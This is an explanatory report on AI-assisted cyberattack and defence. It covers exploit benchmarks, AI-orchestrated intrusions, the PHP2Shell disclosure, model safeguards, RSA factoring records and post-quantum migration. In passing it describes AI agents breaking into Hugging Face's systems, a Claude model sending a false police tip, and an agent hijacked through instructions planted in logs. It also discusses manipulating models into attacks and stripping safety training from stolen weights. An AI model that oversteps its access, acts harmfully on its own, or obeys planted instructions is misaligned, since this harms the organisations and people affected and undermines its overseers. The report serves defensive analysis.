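ExploitGym is narrower than AISI's ranges, but it uses flaws from real software. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 193 involve the Linux kernel, and 185 involve the part of Google's browser software that runs code from web pages. An agent receives the software, a description of a known flaw, and an input that triggers it. The agent must use the flaw to run code without permission and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Another AI agent then checks that the first agent used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

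In May 2026, with two hours per task and the software's standard defences turned off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17 percent) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13 percent). The defences were designed with human attackers in mind. When Wang and colleagues turned them back on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

When two models were given six hours per task, only the stronger one benefited much from the extra time. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first half hour and then made almost no progress, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. A fixed time limit can therefore hide much of the difference between two models.

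Failures considerably raise the cost of a successful attack. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task across all 898 tasks, or about $259 per success with failures included. Wang and colleagues don't report a human cost or score for comparison. They also don't know whether every flaw is exploitable, so the highest possible score is unknown.

OpenAI has since reported higher scores. Its specialised GPT-6 Cyber reached 48.5 percent in November, compared with 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). But scores from different announcements are hard to compare, because test conditions evidently affect them a lot. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 25.95 percent for GPT-5.5 in June, about twice what Wang and colleagues found. It also gives 39.5 percent for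 GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is higher than the November score for its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Models may also do well on published flaws because they saw them in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, another test that uses known flaws. OpenAI suspected this problem and made a new version of the test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39 percent on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

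In Irregular's largest test, models attack current products with no planted flaws, so that they cannot rely on published answers. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reached a more alarming conclusion. It rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, OpenAI's highest category, which the company had never used before. The rating means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on one from start to finish, with little or no human guidance. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. The two companies may disagree as much about what counts as hardened as about what Astra can do.

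### What real attackers have done with AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case, a campaign that targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic attributed it "with high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group used Claude Code to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work, from researching its targets to preparing data for removal. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025) reports that the automated work also included developing the attacks and taking the data out.

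The people in the group chose whom to attack and manipulated Claude into taking part. They did only a small share of the work, but that share could include the most important decisions. Anthropic presumably knew more about what the group did with Claude than about what it did elsewhere, so the true share of human work may be higher. The figure of 30 is the number of organisations the group targeted, not the number it broke into.

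In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Attackers had hit organisations in several industries with software that lets AI agents carry out much of an intrusion. Developers originally made this software to test an organisation's defences with its permission. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, against the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

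People still have to pick the victims and start the software. The agents then search more thoroughly than a person would, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. Yet the NCSC found that the agents exploited no new weaknesses, and that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks. It also found the agents noisy and easy to detect, though later versions may be stealthier.

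A third reported case is less detailed. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) refers to suspected Chinese actors who reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August. Booz Allen is a consultancy that wants the United States to speed up its work on AI for attack and defence, so its wider claim that autonomous hacking "has arrived" deserves some caution.

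It is unclear whether attacks overall have become more common. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as of November 3, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise. Both could be true if attackers are using AI for break-ins they would previously have done by hand.

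### Whether AI favours attack or defence

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. An attacker can accept that an agent used on someone else's network will sometimes fail, but a hospital can't as easily accept failures by a defensive agent, which might shut down the wrong machine. Chismon thinks autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

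Low costs also favour the attacker, who can afford to fail often. If an attempt costs $168, as the median Zero Energy run did, and only one in a hundred succeeds, each break-in costs $16,800 on average, which could still be profitable if the victim pays a large ransom. But a company can pay the same $168 to have a model attack its own network first, and it has only one network to test. Fixing what the model finds probably costs more.

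Software makers have a good chance of finding flaws before attackers do. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, has released fixes for several. Large technology companies now repair hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project repaired more than a thousand in October. Each repair removes a flaw that any attacker could have used, but these counts don't show how many flaws remain.

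A fix protects people only after they install it. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours. A browser can update itself overnight, but a factory or hospital may have to test an update first and find a time to shut its machines down. When fixes come out faster, these organisations can end up with more known flaws that they haven't yet fixed.

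Finding flaws early helps least with old systems that nobody can update. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to longstanding weaknesses, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Owners can replace old systems or keep them off the internet, but both options cost more than running a model.

Defenders' clearest advantage is access to the best models. OpenAI says in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that it wants trusted defenders to have these abilities before attackers can use them at scale. Daybreak gives approved security workers models with fewer restrictions, while everyone else gets models that refuse most harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues turned on OpenAI's ordinary filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any ExploitGym attack, although they didn't try to trick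 the filters. In OpenAI's own set of requests designed to get past safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a determined attacker can keep trying the kinds of requests it didn't refuse.

The same restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many security workers were having legitimate requests refused, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to block more of them than it would like. Criminals, meanwhile, can use open-weight models or buy access to closed ones from illegal resellers.

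Open-weight models also limit how long any head start lasts. AISI estimated in July 2026 that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that, on three new cyber ranges, an open-weight model from Moonshot matched a closed model released in June. A browser maker can fix many flaws in five months, but a water company with 20-year-old control systems may still be taking inventory of its equipment.

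## Defending software and encryption against AI-assisted attack

A few months' head start on attackers does little for defenders if patches take just as long to reach the machines that need them. AI speeds up some of the steps between finding a flaw and installing the fix far more than others.

### From discovery to installation

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker checks the report, writes a fix and tests whether it breaks anything else. Both sides keep the flaw secret until an agreed date, an arrangement called an embargo. On that date, the maker releases the fix and describes the flaw publicly, normally under a CVE number, a shared identifier for the flaw. In July 2026, the NSA and partner agencies published guidance on setting up such a process, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security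 Researchers*.

Whoever runs the software still has to install the fix, and its release makes this urgent because anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. That gives attackers a much easier starting point than searching for a flaw from scratch. ExecutiveGov reported a joint warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation.

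An organisation's exposure to a flaw is the time between the first working attack and the installation of the fix:

E = max(0, I − A)

where A is the day on which an attacker first has a working attack and I is the day on which the organisation installs the fix. If the fix comes first, exposure is zero. The numbers in this table are invented, and day 0 is the day the maker releases the fix.

| Invented case | Working attack (A) | Fix installed (I) | Exposure (E) |
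|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers study the fix, and the organisation takes two months to install it | Day 10 | Day 60 | 50 days |
| AI finds the flaw sooner, so the maker releases the fix 60 days earlier | Day 10 | Day 60 | 50 days |
| Attackers also use AI to study the fix | Day 1 | Day 60 | 59 days |
| The organisation installs the fix in two days | Day 1 | Day 2 | 1 day |

Finding the flaw sooner moves everything 60 days earlier, but exposure stays at 50 days because the attackers and the organisation both start work when the fix is released. Finding it sooner does reduce exposure if attackers already know about the flaw. If they had a working attack 100 days before the original release date, exposure would be 160 days, and releasing the fix 60 days sooner would cut it to 100. The value of hunting for flaws with AI therefore depends partly on how often attackers find the same flaws independently,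 which is hard to know.

The backlog that faster discovery can create is easy to estimate. The average number of fixes waiting for installation is the number that arrive each month multiplied by the number of months each one waits. An organisation that receives 10 fixes a month and takes two months over each has about 20 known flaws open at any time. If AI raises the number to 40 a month, the organisation has 80 open flaws, and would have to install each fix in about two weeks to get back to 20. (These numbers are invented too.)

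### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on around 70 percent of websites. In October 2026, its maintainers repaired two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let someone without an account run code on a server. The flaws were more than a decade old, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). Researchers had found several worrying bugs in 2024, but they stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, knew about one of the two flaws in 2024 and stalled for months over a fix.

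The security firm Calif found the first flaw in August 2026 with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, said it found the flaws independently a few weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch serious flaws before criminals do, while Calif said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Calif also said it had used only generally available models and no special tools.

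If two teams could find the flaws within weeks of each other, a criminal group could probably have found them too. Calif's account makes this seem more likely, because criminals may be able to get the same models, though they might not know PHP as well.

Most of the exact dates below come from GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), which tracks attacks on decoy servers.

| Date (2026) | Event |
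|---|---|
| August | Calif finds the first flaw |
| October 12 | PHP's maintainers reserve CVE numbers for both flaws |
| October 17 | First attack attempts that Amazon later found in its records |
| October 19 to 21 | Word spreads, and organisations take websites offline |
| October 21 | PHP's maintainers release the fixes |
| October 26 | CISA adds the flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit |
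| October 28 | Two attacks succeed on GreyNoise's decoys |

The embargo failed before the fixes were ready for everyone. Chainguard, a software supplier, shipped fixes to its customers early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified this. ericlbarnes (2026) argued in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports did not hold up and that Chainguard had made the wrong decision.

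Shipping a fix early protects a supplier's own customers but lets attackers study it while everyone else is still waiting for theirs. A supplier has much less reason to wait if attackers already have a working attack. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) notes that Amazon's records show attempts four days before the official release. But *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) cites dozens of experts who had said by October 23 that no attempt had succeeded and that most of the published demonstrations worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. This supports the criticism of Chainguard, though Lorenc had to decide without that information.

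Some organisations avoided the risk by making their services less available. Britain's NCSC and the EU's cyber agency, CERT-EU, advised taking systems offline before the fix was ready. Japanese banks went offline, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

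A less disruptive option was to put a filter in front of the server to block requests resembling the attack. The security company CrowdSec had such a filter running 3 hours and 47 minutes before the official fix, according to its *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026). The filter blocked requests from 17 internet addresses before the CVE records appeared. A filter leaves the flaw in place, and an attacker may find a request that it doesn't recognise, so it can only reduce the risk until the fix is installed.

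The number of attempts overstated the danger. By October 28, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses, of which two had succeeded, both from the same address. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* had reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoys by October 26. In both cases, the attacks succeeded against machines deliberately left vulnerable. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack but then withdrew the report. John Hultquist of Google said that limited exploitation might already have begun, although his team had not confirmed any. Some real websites may have been breached without their owners noticing.

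An organisation that installed the fix within four days would have done so before any of these confirmed successful attacks. Nobody could have known on October 20 how long attackers would need, so this doesn't make the emergency response an overreaction. Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, found the flaws more complicated to exploit than expected. If they had been easier to exploit, the same response might have been too slow.

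The PHP case is also better evidence about finding vulnerabilities than about installing fixes. Arghire reports that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. The maintainers released fixes for four series, 8.2 to 8.5, so the owner of a server running an older series might need a larger upgrade that could break the website. Anyone who had put off that upgrade was still becoming more exposed in December.

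### Giving defenders the strongest models first

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders strong models first. Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations look for and repair flaws in important software.

In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) says that Anthropic discussed Mythos's ability to turn flaws into working attacks when it restricted access to the model. He considers this ability much more dangerous than finding flaws alone, and notes that Anthropic's Fable is more likely than Mythos to refuse requests for such attacks. A developer could therefore let many customers use its models to find flaws, but let only a few use them to exploit those flaws.

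Defenders also need to know whether someone can exploit a flaw. PHP's maintainers were busy in 2024 and could easily postpone a bug that nobody could exploit. Calif's working attack showed that this one needed a prompt fix. If a model refuses to build such demonstrations, its users may have a long list of possible flaws and little idea which to fix first.

A programme like Glasswing can do the most good with software that many people use. Fixing one flaw in a browser protects everyone who installs the update. The programme does much less for a hospital's custom booking system, which no outside partner has a reason to examine.

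Daybreak includes $1 billion in subsidised access for organisations with few resources. Calif made the PHP discovery with generally available models, so it is weak evidence for restricting models and better evidence for paying skilled people to examine neglected software. Calif said that no model could yet find "all bugs" when given simple prompts.

Defenders may not have much time. CyberScoop reported that the Five Eyes agencies expected advanced hacking abilities, like those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models, to be broadly available within the year.

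### Safeguards that block defenders

The restrictions meant to stop attackers also hampered Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and other material the agents had used. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it ran on its own machines.

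Hugging Face complained that its own investigation was blocked while the attacker was bound by no usage policy. Willison argues that such restrictions may make people less safe overall, since open-weight models appear to have few of them and users can probably remove any they have. When he asked Claude Fable 5 to proofread his article about the incident, the service switched him to a less capable model.

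He is right about the inconvenience, but one investigation can't show that the restrictions do more harm than good. Hugging Face found a working substitute, so the main harm may have been lost time. The restrictions also make some attacks harder or more expensive, and those benefits don't appear in a defender's account of an incident.

A filter that checks only a request's text will probably keep making this mistake, because investigators and attackers often need to discuss the same commands. A programme such as Daybreak checks who is asking instead, but approval takes time, and an organisation under attack may have only hours. Companies would do better to get approval before they need it, or to keep a capable open-weight model ready on their own machines. Developers who grant approval would have to watch for attackers who steal an approved account.

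### Why encryption needs different work

Fixing PHP meant changing one program and getting everyone to install the new version. Encryption can fail even when every program works as intended, because its security depends on a mathematical problem that is assumed to be too hard to solve. If someone finds an easier solution, every system that relies on that problem becomes weaker at once. Encryption protects bank logins, calls and Wi-Fi networks, and helps secure cars and power grids, as Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

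Replacing an encryption method usually requires changes at both ends of a connection. A website, for example, can't use a new method with a browser that doesn't support it. According to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade* (Sabin, 2026), some equipment has its encryption built in for its whole working life, so the owner may have to buy new hardware.

A new encryption method also doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they are able to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital's messages must stay secret for 15 years, changing its encryption takes five years, and a practical attack appears in 12 years. An eavesdropper could read a message recorded today three years too soon, and a message sent at the end of the fifth year eight years too soon. Five years of the hospital's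 messages would be exposed even though it finished the change seven years before the attack appeared.

### The RSA records of September 2026

RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number, which means finding the primes that multiply to make it. Multiplying 101 by 103 to get 10,403 is easy, but working backwards from 10,403 takes longer. RSA uses primes hundreds of digits long. Researchers measure progress by factoring challenge numbers, and the public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020.

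AI coding agents helped break that record twice in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on September 3 with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on September 19 with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and Lu and Weis used machines that would otherwise have been idle. The progress came from better engineering and cheap computing power, not from a new mathematical method.

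With the best published method for ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a large number N grows roughly as

W ≈ exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

This estimate is rough because it leaves out memory and smaller factors. Factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. This makes it plausible that, as Weis warns, many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. A 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as an 896-bit one, and going from 2,048 to 3,072 bits multiplies the work by several million.

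The records are therefore a good reason to replace any remaining 1,024-bit keys, but they aren't evidence that anyone can break 2,048-bit RSA. The safety margin for 2,048-bit keys depends on the formula, which describes the best published method. A better method could remove much of that margin without more computing power.

### What the December warning disclosed

On November 30, Anthropic reported that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards intended to replace methods such as RSA. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* explains that the attack requires a quantum computer and is considerably slower than existing methods at current key sizes, beating them only at much larger ones. Anthropic still recommends both standards,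 although it says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices. *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) also describes the findings as theoretical and no threat to current systems.

Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had told them of discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The statement did not identify the discoveries, which may be separate from the research above. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to this cryptography, but they urged industry and government to upgrade quickly. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the advice the same day.

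The agencies did not name the companies or the affected methods. Several people have tried to identify them, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their statements.

| Statement | Who made it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use | The three agencies | Private disclosures to the government |
| There is no immediate, widespread threat | The three agencies | Their own assessment, made with the companies |
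| People should assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are affected | Matthew Prince, head of Cloudflare | A briefing whose contents he hasn't disclosed |
| An ordinary computer may be able to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves | Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected encryption library | Which methods the NSA's guidance flagged |
| Somebody has "broken" P-256, one of those curves | Bruce Schneier, a security expert | A source he calls reliable but doesn't name |
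| People are reading too much into the advisories | Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA | His own judgement |

Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different mathematical problem from RSA and is also common on the internet. Prince has said that his company was briefed, so his advice is worth more than an outsider's guess, but advising people to assume the worst isn't the same as reporting that it has happened. Valsorda's inference is weaker than it may look because, as Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds*, the NSA's guidance is for operators to remove methods that were never approved for its most sensitive systems, and the agency doesn't say there that anyone has broken or weakened them.

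Schneier's source could be right and the attack still be impractical, because cryptographers may call a method "broken" when an attack needs fewer steps than it should. An attack on P-256 should take about 2^128 steps. A hypothetical new attack that took 2^100 steps would be more than 200 million times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years.

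The unpublished discoveries are probably more than Anthropic's lattice research, because the NSA referred to several companies and its guidance leaves the lattice-based standards unchanged. But the agencies haven't confirmed this. In a December 3 statement, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian observes that this seems to refer to the published lattice work and not to the private disclosures. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

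Soghoian also raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to use them. He offers no evidence that it did, and says only people with access to classified information could know.

Keeping the details private resembles the embargo on the PHP flaws, and Prince says researchers have given the industry time to act. But the PHP embargo lasted a few months at most and still leaked. Replacing encryption takes years, and more people will need to know something about the problem as the work spreads. Secrecy also makes it harder for organisations to decide what to replace first. If only one kind of elliptic curve is in danger, some organisations are about to spend money replacing the wrong systems first.

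### Moving to post-quantum cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography is a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers, according to the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that secure RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography much faster than an ordinary computer. The new methods run on ordinary computers and rely on different mathematics, so they could also help if AI finds a way to attack the old methods without a quantum computer.

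An organisation first has to find out where it uses encryption. This is hard because encryption is inside web servers, door locks, backup systems and software that other companies supply. In 2023, CISA, the NSA and NIST asked organisations, especially those that support critical infrastructure, to draw up a "quantum-readiness roadmap". Organisations that did so have a head start.

The next step is to decide what to replace first. NIST says to start with high-risk and critical systems. Encryption that protects long-term secrets is also a priority, because someone may already be recording the encrypted data. This is one reason to replace the encryption of messages before the digital signatures that prove who made a document or program. A spy can record a message now and read it in 2040, but a signature forged in 2040 can't change a software update installed in 2026.

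New purchases should support the new methods from the start. The NSA warns that buying equipment without them could create lasting weaknesses and force costly replacements. It also recommends "cryptographic agility", building systems so that engineers can swap one method for another without rebuilding the rest. Anthropic's lattice result makes this more important, because the new methods may also need replacing one day.

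Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, said the NSA's urgency surprised him because the post-quantum methods are all relatively new. Researchers have had much less time to attack them than to attack RSA, which has withstood decades of attempts to break it. Engineers can reduce this risk by combining an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both to read a message. The combination adds some complexity and more data to each connection, but for most systems it is safer than relying on either method alone.

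Systems need testing before they change to new encryption methods, because a device may reject the larger keys those methods use, or an old program may fail to connect. Soghoian worries that a rushed upgrade on the scale of the year 2000 preparations, but without the years of planning and testing, could take down important systems. That is a good reason to begin the inventory and testing immediately, but not to rush the switch itself.

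For systems that can't yet replace their encryption methods, the NSA's guidance suggests that larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, may serve as a stopgap. These would resist better engineering of the sort that produced the September records, but not a large quantum computer, and perhaps not a new mathematical attack. Once a replacement works, the organisation should switch off the old method, because an attacker may be able to trick the two ends of a connection into using the weaker method if both are available.

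An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives US federal agencies until 2035 to finish replacing older cryptographic standards. According to Matishak and Martin, the order sets earlier deadlines for the most important systems: 2030 for the methods that establish encryption keys and 2031 for digital signatures. Google had already moved its recommended deadline to 2029. NIST says it will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older standards, so organisations that planned around 2035 may have to start again.

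### Who lacks the staff or money

The PHP Foundation is an example of an organisation that many others depend on but few fund. It called its two-year delay "a structural failure" and wants companies that rely on PHP to fund its security work. An AI model can find flaws in such software in an afternoon, but the maintainers still have to check each report and agree on a fix. Companies that send more reports without more funding may make the delay worse.

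Many small businesses don't employ anyone who could list the encryption in their systems, let alone replace it. Those that rent modern services will get much of the new encryption automatically as browser makers and cloud providers update their products. A clinic with its own old server may have to hire someone to update it, and a factory may need an update from a supplier that has closed.

In their joint statement, the agencies say that leading companies in sectors such as energy and healthcare are responsible for providing secure services, and promise more government engagement to help them. OpenAI's subsidised model access is more concrete, but organisations still have to approve budgets and replace old equipment themselves. Money for technicians and new equipment would probably reduce their exposure more than another tool for finding flaws.

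## Dividing the work between the three classes

Developers, banks and hospitals can get more from a limited security budget by choosing measures that work against more than one of the three classes of risk. They also need to know which measures help with one class but make another worse.

| Measure | AI as target | AI as attacker | AI as tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on a developer's outgoing traffic | Helps | Helps | No direct effect |
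| Background checks on staff | Helps | No effect | Little effect |
| Installing software fixes quickly | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Removing training tasks that reward cheating | No effect | Helps | No effect |
| Filters that refuse hacking requests | Little effect | Helps | Helps, but blocks some defenders |
| Dividing research into secret compartments | Helps | Harms, if it keeps reviewers out | No effect |
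| Early access to strong models for defenders | Harms slightly | Harms slightly | Helps |
| Defence run by AI agents | Helps | Harms | Helps |

Installing fixes quickly helps in every class because a spy, an escaped agent and a criminal may all try the same flaw.

Limits on outgoing traffic hinder both thieves and misbehaving models. A cap on volume stops a spy or the model itself from copying a huge file quickly. It would not have stopped the false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police, because a web form takes up a few kilobytes at most. A list of approved destinations would have stopped the tip, but a patient thief might still send weights out through an approved site, so a developer needs both the cap and the list.

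AI-run defence is the hardest entry to judge. Security staff receive far more alerts than they can read, and an agent can read them all. But the agent has to see most of the network to be useful, and it can stop an attack only if it can disconnect machines or cancel accounts. A disloyal insider would want the same access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent can reach 20 of a company's 5,000 machines and a defensive agent can reach all of them. An attacker who hijacks the defensive agent, perhaps by planting instructions in a log that it reads, can reach 250 times as many machines as one who hijacks the coding agent.

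The company can reduce this risk by separating reading from acting. The agent reads everything but can only raise an alarm, and an ordinary program responds with one of a few reversible actions, such as disconnecting a single machine. An attacker could still trigger false alarms to disconnect machines, so a hospital would have to exempt the ones that keep patients alive.

### How a failure in one class feeds another

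Stolen weights strengthen attackers in four steps. A thief gets into the developer's network, copies the weights, removes the model's refusals and uses it against other people. The refusals can be removed cheaply. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said that his research group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Once the thief starts using the model, thousands of organisations may have to defend themselves. Stopping the attack at the second step therefore takes the least effort, because one developer can protect all of those organisations by keeping the copied weights from leaving its network.

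This advantage doesn't last. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a 2025 meeting of about 50 experts, many of whom argued that a stolen model could make attackers more dangerous even when rival developers seem close behind. They were especially worried about groups that could never train such a model themselves. But those groups can download an open-weight equivalent once one exists, and at hacking, an equivalent has recently taken four to seven months to appear. After that, attacks can be stopped only at the victims, who will be better prepared only if software makers and their customers have used the delay to fix flaws.

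The second chain runs in the opposite direction: attackers can use AI to steal weights. Models make each attempt cheaper, and an attacker who can afford a hundred attempts instead of ten is much more likely to get in. Ordinary measures to keep attackers out are still worth funding first, since they would have prevented nearly all the AI-run attacks that the NCSC saw in 2026. But a developer that relies on those measures alone will become less safe as attempts get cheaper.

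For weights, this chain is easiest to break where data leaves the developer's network. A cap on outgoing data slows the copying no matter how many ways in the attackers have found, and the attackers have to stay hidden until it finishes, which current models can't do reliably. The cap doesn't protect research methods, which are small enough to send out in a second, so the developer has to protect those by limiting what any one account can read.

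The two chains can also form a loop, in which a thief uses one stolen model to try to steal the next. Developers therefore have a reason to raise security before a model is finished, because if they wait for the first theft, they may then face a stronger attacker.

### Where defences conflict

Outside review conflicts with secrecy, because every outside tester is another party that could leak a model or lose control of it. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026 happened in an outside organisation's test environment. Anthropic admits that its security drive in the spring of 2026 overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". But if a developer allows no outside testers, everyone else has to rely on its own account of its failures.

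The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tries to provide for both outside evaluation and security. Under the code, developers should give qualified evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, which is also the version an attacker would most want. Evaluators need suitable security. A developer can't normally delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days, though it can ask for longer if publishing would make the risk materially worse. This gives evaluators more independence than METR had when it studied OpenAI's agents.

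Governments can be secretive too. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 led to a federal framework for reviewing frontier models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who could read it. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition argued that Congress needs the framework to write its own rules. There is a fair case for hiding the details of tests, since attackers or developers could prepare for them, but it is much harder to see why the list of covered models should be secret.

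Giving more defenders access to a model increases the risk of leaks. Anthropic first offered Mythos to a small group of trusted partners, then added 150 organisations in June (Fortune, 2026). If each of those 150 had an independent 1 percent chance per year of losing control of its account, the chance of at least one doing so within a year would be about 78 percent. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing security rules for partners that use Mythos 5, which runs without the usual filters against hacking.

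A stolen account is a much smaller loss than stolen weights, because the developer can close the account. Wide access is therefore reasonable as long as partners use the model through the developer's service and the developer watches for strange behaviour. Sending partners a copy of the weights would give up that protection.

Anthropic's efforts give some idea of how much isolation can slow research. In April 2026, it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month so that staff could rebuild the system and repair faulty tasks. After the summer's incidents, it paused riskier training for several weeks, and some of that training had not resumed by the end of August. One company can tolerate these delays, but they are about as long as the gap between some competing releases.

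Competition makes such delays harder to accept. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the break-in at Hugging Face, while executives were pressing for faster testing. Anthropic wants a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. Such an arrangement would benefit Anthropic, which would no longer fall behind competitors by being careful, but it would also benefit any other company that wants to spend more on isolation.

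### What laws, agreements and company policies require

| Rule | Force | Class it covers least |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Optional, but a recognised way to comply with a binding law | AI as tool |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on large developers | AI as tool |
| White House accord | Voluntary | AI as target |
| Developers' own safety frameworks | Written by each company, partly enforceable in California | AI as attacker |

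Developers that don't want to follow the EU's Code of Practice may show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information or recall a model were due to start on August 2, 2026.

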